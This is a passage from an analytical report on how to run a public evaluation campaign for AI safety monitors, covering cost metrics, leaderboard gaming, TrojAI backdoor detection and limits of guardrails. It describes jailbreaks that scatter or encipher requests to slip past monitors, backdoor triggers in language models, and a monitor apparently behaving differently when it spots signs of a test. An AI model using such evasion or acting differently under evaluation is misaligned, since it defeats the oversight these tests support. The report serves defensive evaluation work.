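| Model that answers 5% of harmful requests, alone | 5% | 0.1% | 0.15 |
| The same model with the monitor | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.20 |

The monitor helps the first model but makes the second worse, because it stops too few additional attacks on the second to justify the harmless requests it blocks. A missed attack now does harm only a fraction a of the time, so false alarms should be weighted by about β / a. That weight is 500 for the first model, which raises the threshold from 4.6 to 6.2. For the second it is 2,000, well above 900, the highest weight at which this monitor is worth using.

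The formula assumes that the monitor and the model make independent errors. Kinnunen and colleagues also assume independence, partly so that different organisations can measure the two parts separately. The assumption is more plausible in their case because a verifier checks identity and a detector checks whether speech is genuine. A monitor and a refusing model both check for harm, so a disguised request that gets past one may well get past the other. Suppose the monitor still misses 10% of harmful requests overall, but 40% of those that the first model would answer. The pair then answers 8% of harmful requests instead of 2%, and the cost is 0.28, hardly better than the model alone.

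The host should therefore run the monitor and the model it protects together and count the final outcomes. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024) made this change for voice security in *a-DCF*. Their function assigns a cost and an assumed share to each of the three kinds of caller but looks only at the final decision, so it works for any design and does not assume independence. For monitors, the final decision would be whether the user received an answer, and for harmful requests someone would also have to judge the answer. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a guard together with the model it protects, but it counts whether a reply was delivered, not whether the reply helped with anything harmful.

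The quality of the answer matters because a disguise that gets past the monitor can also confuse the model. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that scatter a request through a longer text and disguise the reply. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% with the first attack and to 49% with the second. An attacker therefore gains less from getting past the monitor with the first attack.

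Joint scoring also determines how to treat flags on conversations in which the model would have refused anyway. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms, and with most of the models they tried, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of such conversations. The tandem function, by contrast, does not penalize blocking an attack that the other part would have stopped. Omitting the penalty is reasonable for automatic blocking, but under human review each flag still takes a reviewer's time.

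A joint score depends on the model as well as the monitor, so a ranking of monitors with one model may not hold with another. The host could use two fixed models, one that refuses readily and one that rarely does, and publish a ranking for each.

ASVspoof's main metric in 2019 was the minimum cost, meaning the cost at the threshold that works best on the evaluation data. Kinnunen and colleagues later set the thresholds of two leading detectors for synthetic and converted speech on development data instead, and the cost rose from 0.04 to 0.33 for one and from 0.08 to 0.50 for the other. For replayed recordings, costs hardly changed. Kinnunen and colleagues suggest that the synthetic attacks varied more because many groups had made them, while one simulation had produced all the replays. Jailbreaks also come from many people, so monitors' costs are more likely to rise sharply, as they did for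 synthetic speech.

*ASVspoof 5* (2024) reports that the 2024 challenge encouraged teams to submit log-likelihood ratios but did not require them, and that it ranked detectors by minimum cost. *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024), from one of the entrants, notes that the main metric for combined systems did not depend on whether the final scores were calibrated. Organisers who want usable thresholds should rank by actual cost.

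### Timing and computing cost

A flag that arrives after an agent has sent stolen data can't prevent the theft. For the two profiles that block exchanges, the host should count such a flag as a miss. Under human review, a late flag still has some value because the operator can ban the account or warn the victim. The host could give late flags full credit under that profile and also publish what share of flags were late.

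Schirmer and colleagues measure detection delay, the average share of a conversation that has passed when the monitor correctly raises an alarm. The average leaves out missed attacks, so a monitor that catches only obvious attacks, but catches them at the first message, would look very fast. The delay therefore means little without the miss rate. The harm window used by Pramod and colleagues gives more detail but needs a label for when harm begins.

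Computing cost varies widely between monitors that perform about equally. In *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests how well models apply a supplied policy, GPT-5.5 scored highest, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 performed comparably at much lower cost. Cheaper monitoring can also be less accurate. Schirmer and colleagues tested how well mathematical errors could be detected by a separate checking model and by the probabilities that a language model already produces as it writes. At a false alarm rate of around 30%, the separate model caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while the probabilities caught about half.

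The number of tokens a monitor processes depends on its design. For a conversation of 68 messages, each 100 tokens long, a monitor that scores each message alone processes 6,800 tokens. One that rereads the whole conversation so far at each new message processes about 235,000, although storing earlier results can reduce the computation considerably.

The amount of compute a two-stage monitor uses also depends on the traffic. In Anthropic's newest system, the first stage passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second. That share would rise during a wave of attacks, so the host should measure compute use on ordinary traffic and again on attack traffic.

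*SoK* (2025), a review of jailbreak guardrails, defines added delay as the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it, and defines added memory the same way. The few users whose requests reach a second stage can wait much longer than average, so the host should also publish the delay that only 1% of exchanges exceed.

The detection cost gives a rough idea of how much computing is worth paying for. If a wrongful block costs the operator of the invented service one dollar, the middle monitor saves about $80,000 over 10 million exchanges, so it is worth running only if it costs less than 0.8 cents per exchange. The host should leave this calculation to operators and publish detection and computing costs separately, since prices change faster than error rates.

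### The case against a single number

One could still object to summarising a monitor's performance as a single cost. The spam track's organisers refused to add up two kinds of harm because they thought the two had no common unit. The cost function also treats every false alarm as equally bad, although blocking 2% of requests may drive customers away and blocking 0.01% may go unnoticed. A monitor can also score well overall while missing every attack of one kind.

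The host can address that last problem by also publishing each monitor's result on the attacks it handles worst. *ASVspoof 2019* (2021) does this for selected cases, reporting a detector's cost on its worst attack type alongside the result for all attacks pooled. A table of miss rates by attack family would do the same for monitors. The host could also cap false alarms in each profile, for example at 0.5% of harmless traffic, and disqualify any monitor that exceeds the cap, however few attacks it misses.

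The objection about common units is harder to answer, but a host must weigh misses against false alarms even without a cost function. Ranking monitors by recall at a fixed false alarm rate, for example, already trades one error against the other. If the host left the weights unstated, it would also be hard to tell a badly set threshold from a different opinion about how much each error matters, as it was in the spam track.

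Ranking the monitors separately for each profile keeps the weights visible, and the host should not average the three profiles. NIST averages its speaker recognition costs over two operating points, but their β values are within a factor of about five of each other. The loose monitor would score 0.76 if averaged over the three profiles here, far behind the other two at about 0.15 and 0.14, although it is the best of the three at stopping catastrophic misuse.

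## How such a campaign can be gamed or become obsolete

A team that submits often enough can learn about the hidden labels from its own scores, and so do better on the test without improving its monitor.

### Learning the hidden set

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on a contest with yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each item. The vote adds up the small advantage that each kept set has on the hidden labels. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the final entry would score about 61%, but it would be right only half the time on new items.

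Hiding the test items doesn't stop this attack. A program can compute a random-looking answer from each item's text, so a team can carry out the whole attack with sealed software. Few teams would cheat this crudely, but trying dozens of versions and keeping whichever scores best is a milder form of the same thing.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Under ordinary scoring, the attack inflates the score roughly in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test items. Under the Ladder, the error in a team's best score is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which hardly grows with k.

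The Ladder's drawback is that developers get no feedback on small improvements. One version calculates the required improvement from how much the errors of the new and old submissions differ from item to item. If two versions of a monitor disagree on a tenth of 4,000 items, the new one must improve by about half a percentage point before its score appears. A team with several accounts can also get around the limit. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed under the Ladder grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so the host has to check who is behind each entry.

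Overfitting (tuning to the particular test items) may be a small problem in real contests. Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's.

*The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* describes NIST's 2020 challenge on telephone speech. NIST put about 30% of the speakers in a Progress set, which it used to update a live leaderboard, and the rest in a Test set. Teams had to score every trial without knowing which set it belonged to. They could submit three times a day, and 33 teams had made more than 4,400 valid submissions by December 2021.

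The teams probably did little overfitting to the Progress set, since their systems did slightly better on the Test set. An easier Test set could hide some overfitting, and NIST speculated that the mix of languages had made it easier. However, *NIST SRE CTS Superset* (Sadjadi, 2021) reports that NIST's own baseline system did slightly worse on the Test set, with a minimum cost of 0.206 against 0.190 on the Progress set in one version.

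Splitting the data into Progress and Test sets leaves less for each, and scores on the smaller Progress set were less certain. NIST also updated a public Test leaderboard from time to time, which gave teams some feedback on the Test set too. A campaign for monitors should release its final scores only once.

### Entering many versions and publishing one

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies had tested many private versions of a model there and could then publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

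The highest of several noisy scores is, on average, too high. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site. Arena, which runs the site, replied correctly that the difference was just noise because the margins of error overlapped, but a company that can pick the higher score still benefits from that noise.

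The size of the benefit is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it but gave inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in. It also promised to mark a company's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena had not at first addressed the main point, that companies could hide their weaker scores.

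Arena's defence would not work for a fixed test set, because there are no new votes to correct a lucky score. Suppose a company enters 27 versions of a monitor, each with a true miss rate of 10%, and their errors on 300 attacks are independent. On average, the best-scoring version would miss only about 20 attacks, a measured miss rate below 7%. Real versions of one monitor make many of the same errors, so the gain would usually be smaller.

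Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing every leaderboard score and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. In its face recognition tests, NIST already records any developer's withdrawal once it has the software. However, companies may avoid entering experimental monitors if a failure stays on record. A host could reduce this deterrent by offering a separate practice set and asking each team to name its main entry before the final test.

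### Learning how the host made the test

A detector can also score well by recognising how the host built the test. The best evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. NIST ran the tests, which involved finding backdoors in AI models. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a coloured shape on a traffic sign or a particular phrase.

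*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a format much like the one proposed here for monitors. Teams submitted sealed containers, which NIST ran without a network connection, and NIST limited how often each team could submit. In the round checked for overfitting, detectors did not do much better on the test set than on another set that NIST had held back, so the teams had apparently not extracted the hidden answers.

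Many detectors were too specialised. The evaluators ran the detectors from each of three rounds of image tests on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well in the round they were built for but poorly in the rounds before and after it. Another team's detectors worked on a wider range of models with each round, so specialisation was not inevitable.

In one round with large language models, NIST included a backdoored model only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams had perfect AUCs. The evaluators then tested these teams' best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and performance fell to about chance in the worst case. Weak backdoors may simply be harder to find, and 12 models is a small sample. In an earlier question-answering round, a similar change typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05.

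An experiment with probes gives clearer evidence of a shortcut. The evaluators trained the probes on a language model to detect when a backdoor was active. When the harmless texts contained no trigger-like phrase, the probes did well even at the input layer, where the model had not yet processed anything, probably because they were just detecting the trigger phrase. When the evaluators added false triggers to the harmless texts, probes at the input layer did no better than chance, but probes deeper in the model still worked.

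A test of monitors needs the same kind of control. If every enciphered message in the test is harmful, a monitor can get a perfect score on those messages by flagging anything in cipher. The host should therefore add harmless requests in the same cipher, as well as harmless requests that use role play and other disguises.

Variety takes a lot of computing or labor, however. The TrojAI evaluators trained 19,264 models for the official data sets, plus another 28,235 that were surplus or failed the accuracy rules. Even a simple image model took five to ten hours on a powerful graphics processor. Conversations take less computing, but people have to write and label them.

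### Monitors that run as a company's service

A company that runs its own monitor during a test receives every item the host sends. Singh and colleagues report that companies serving their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect all the prompts those models receive, while others have to request a 20% share. In one experiment, a model they trained on a mixture containing 70% Arena data had a win rate of 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed benchmark built from similar prompts, compared with 23.5% for a version trained without Arena data.

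Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model as judge, so the result does not show a gain on the live site. But a test of monitors is more like a fixed benchmark than like the live site. Retiring the items after the test, as proposed earlier, limits the damage, but the host has to keep writing new ones.

The company could also recognise the host's account and use a stricter threshold or a different version of the monitor during the test. Singh and colleagues note that a model on the Arena leaderboard is not guaranteed to match the public version. Such a switch is therefore possible, but this is not evidence that anyone has altered a monitor for a test.

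The host could buy access through ordinary customer accounts to help detect whether a company has switched the monitor it submitted for the one customers get. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of 300 attacks in the official test but only 80% of another 300 attacks of the same kind sent from an undisclosed account. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests. But an account sending hundreds of attacks looks like an attacker's, and the company may ban it. Companies would have to agree to such checks in advance without learning which accounts the host will use.

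A monitor built on a language model might also respond to signs of a test in the conversation, such as an implausibly tidy story, even if no one at the company intended it to. The host can check for such signs beforehand with a crude detector like the one suggested earlier.

### Over-blocking and advertising

If the harmless part of a test consists of questions about recipes and the weather, a monitor can flag every mention of poison without lowering its score. TrojAI had a similar problem. Its detectors often flagged models that were just badly trained, because bad training and a backdoor can both cause consistent mistakes. The evaluators responded partly by making the test models as accurate as they could, which made the results easier to interpret but also removed harmless cases that were likely to cause false alarms.

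Realistic traffic only partly solves the problem. Suppose 1% of harmless conversations concern drugs, weapons or security, and a monitor flags 5% of those but no other harmless ones. Its overall false alarm rate is 0.05%, which adds only 0.05 to its cost at a β of 100, the weight used earlier for automatic blocking. But one in 20 legitimate questions on these subjects would go unanswered. The host should therefore set a separate limit on false alarms for sensitive but harmless conversations, although measuring a rate of 1% would require about 3,000 such conversations.

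Companies will also want to advertise a good result, and first place often means little. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 language-model benchmarks and estimated that luck had inflated the top score by more than one percentage point in seven of them. In 12, the data could not reliably separate several models at the top. NIST's results for the 2020 telephone challenge carry a warning that they are not endorsements, but a buyer who sees only an advertisement will not see that warning.

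The host could publish groups of monitors with statistically similar results instead of exact ranks. It could also require any advertisement to state the monitor's version, the date of the test and the use for which the host scored it. These rules would make a good result less useful for publicity, so some companies might not enter.

### How a test goes out of date

Attacks change after the host has fixed the data, as they did with the spam track's replayed messages and the KDD Cup data. TrojAI's first triggers were coloured shapes on images. By its end, attackers could use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as a trigger, and Reese and colleagues judged traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. Adding new attacks each round keeps a test relevant but makes scores from different years hard to compare. Rerunning last year's monitors on the new attacks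 would show how much harder the test has become.

A test can also saturate, which means that several detectors make almost no errors and the test can no longer rank them. This happened in TrojAI, which had four perfect scores on a test set of only 12 models. If monitors improved from a miss rate of 10% to 1%, the host would need ten times as many attacks to measure the rate equally well. The host could use harder attacks instead, but the miss rate would then no longer describe ordinary attacks.

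Labels also become outdated. A company may change its rules, as Anthropic did for its biology classifier, and allow security questions that it used to block. As models become more capable, a request that once produced a vague answer may produce a working plan. The host should record the experts' reasons for each label so that it can find the items affected by a change. Experts would still have to judge those items again, and scores under the old and new labels would not be comparable.

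Some safeguards may not fit the format. The probe in Anthropic's newest system reads the model's internal activations instead of the prompt or the answer. If a classifier like this also steered the model towards a refusal instead of returning a score, outsiders would have no separate monitor to test.

The host can still send prompts to the whole product and judge the answers. This measures what users and attackers experience, but the host can't tell whether the classifier or the model's own training caused a refusal. The host also can't find a better threshold. Companies could give the host access to the classifier's scores inside their own systems, but they would have to trust the host with more of their technology.

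### What NIST's mathematical result proves

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails (rules and filters around an AI system) is robust against every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unproved.

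Vassilev considers a policy that forbids certain prompts and a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. Vassilev then takes the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

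Suppose that, however large n is, the checker can verify this statement for at least one forbidden prompt. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found a match, and output that prompt. The only part of the program that grows with n is the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. When n is large, the program is therefore shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This contradiction shows that, for large n, the checker can't verify the statement for any forbidden prompt.

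The argument assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power. Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. That limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so if n is large enough, short programs can output all of them and the statement is false. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker cannot verify a false statement, which makes the finite version much weaker.

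The checker cannot prove a particular statement about the length of a computer program. That statement is not about harm, and a monitor can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. A monitor that blocks everything stops every attack, so a proof that some attack always succeeds would have to assume that the monitor lets harmless prompts through. The theorem does not include this assumption. NIST therefore goes further than the proof when it summarizes it as showing that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules. The proof also gives no method for finding an attack and no estimate of how often attacks succeed.

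*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) presents a related theorem about a gatekeeper that must decide which programs written by an AI assistant are safe to run. No set of mechanically checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. For example, a program might look for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and do something forbidden if it finds one. Certifying that program as safe amounts to proving Goldbach's conjecture. With a time limit, the gatekeeper can check every program, but for some it needs nearly the whole limit. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the problem rarely arose unless someone had designed a program to cause it.

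Pérez-Acle's theorem describes the worst case for programs rather than conversations. Neither theorem shows that a particular monitor will fail, but both are reasons not to treat a pass on a fixed test as a permanent guarantee. Gray Swan's hijacking competition provides stronger, practical evidence, because attackers got past every model at least once. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating regularly and planning for quick recovery, so that a new attack requires more resources than attackers have. A monitor's certificate should therefore expire, and it should state which version was tested and how much effort the attackers spent.

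### Three ways to keep a campaign current

Scheduled rounds give every team a new test at the same time. The host can then release the old data, as NIST did when it gave researchers a large training set of 605,760 speech segments from the collections behind its 1996–2012 speaker evaluations. But a new jailbreak may spread months before the next round. The host also could not release private conversations or instructions for weapons, even after retiring them from the test.

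Continuous testing, as in NIST's face recognition evaluations, gives quicker results but keeps the hidden set in use for longer. The host therefore needs limits like the Ladder's and a steady supply of replacement items. When it replaces items, it also has to rerun the older monitors to keep their scores comparable with new ones.

A growing attacker track does the most to keep up with real attackers, but it creates a conflict over disclosure. If the host gives successful attacks to developers immediately, the developers can fix their products, but the attacks become less useful as test items. If the host withholds them until the next round, the test stays hard but users remain exposed. Users' safety should come first, so the host should disclose attacks immediately, and would then have to keep paying for new ones. The collection would also contain mostly attacks that exploit the weaknesses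 of past entrants, so a newcomer with different weaknesses might look better than it is.

A host could sensibly base the main ranking on a yearly round with new data and run the attacker track between rounds. Continuous testing could then mainly check whether an updated monitor still catches old attacks and whether it blocks more harmless requests than before. This check could reveal regressions, but passing it would be little evidence that the monitor catches new attacks. A host that cannot afford all three should probably start with the yearly round.

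### Could a public ranking do harm?

A ranking can create false confidence. A company might install the top monitor and cut back on human review, even though the test never covered its language or its customers. Warnings may not prevent this. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) studied eight computer science researchers and found that all of them distrusted language-model leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. The study is too small to show how common this is, and people who buy monitors may behave differently.

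A ranking could also help attackers by showing them which monitor is weakest, and a table of miss rates by type of attack would show them which methods to try. Vassilev notes that once someone exploits a weakness in one company's system, others soon exploit the same weakness in systems that share it.

Attackers can already test a public product, while most buyers have neither the skill nor the time, so keeping all results secret would hurt buyers more than attackers. The host can still withhold the attacks themselves, give developers time to fix serious weaknesses before it publishes, and report sensitive attack types under numbered labels, as NIST did for some of the masks and photos in its face tests. Some risk remains, because even a numbered label shows that a weakness exists.

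False confidence is harder to prevent, but it can also arise without a public ranking, because buyers would then rely on the companies' own figures, from tests the companies chose. A neutral ranking would probably leave buyers better informed if the host states next to each score which languages, uses and kinds of attack the test did not cover.
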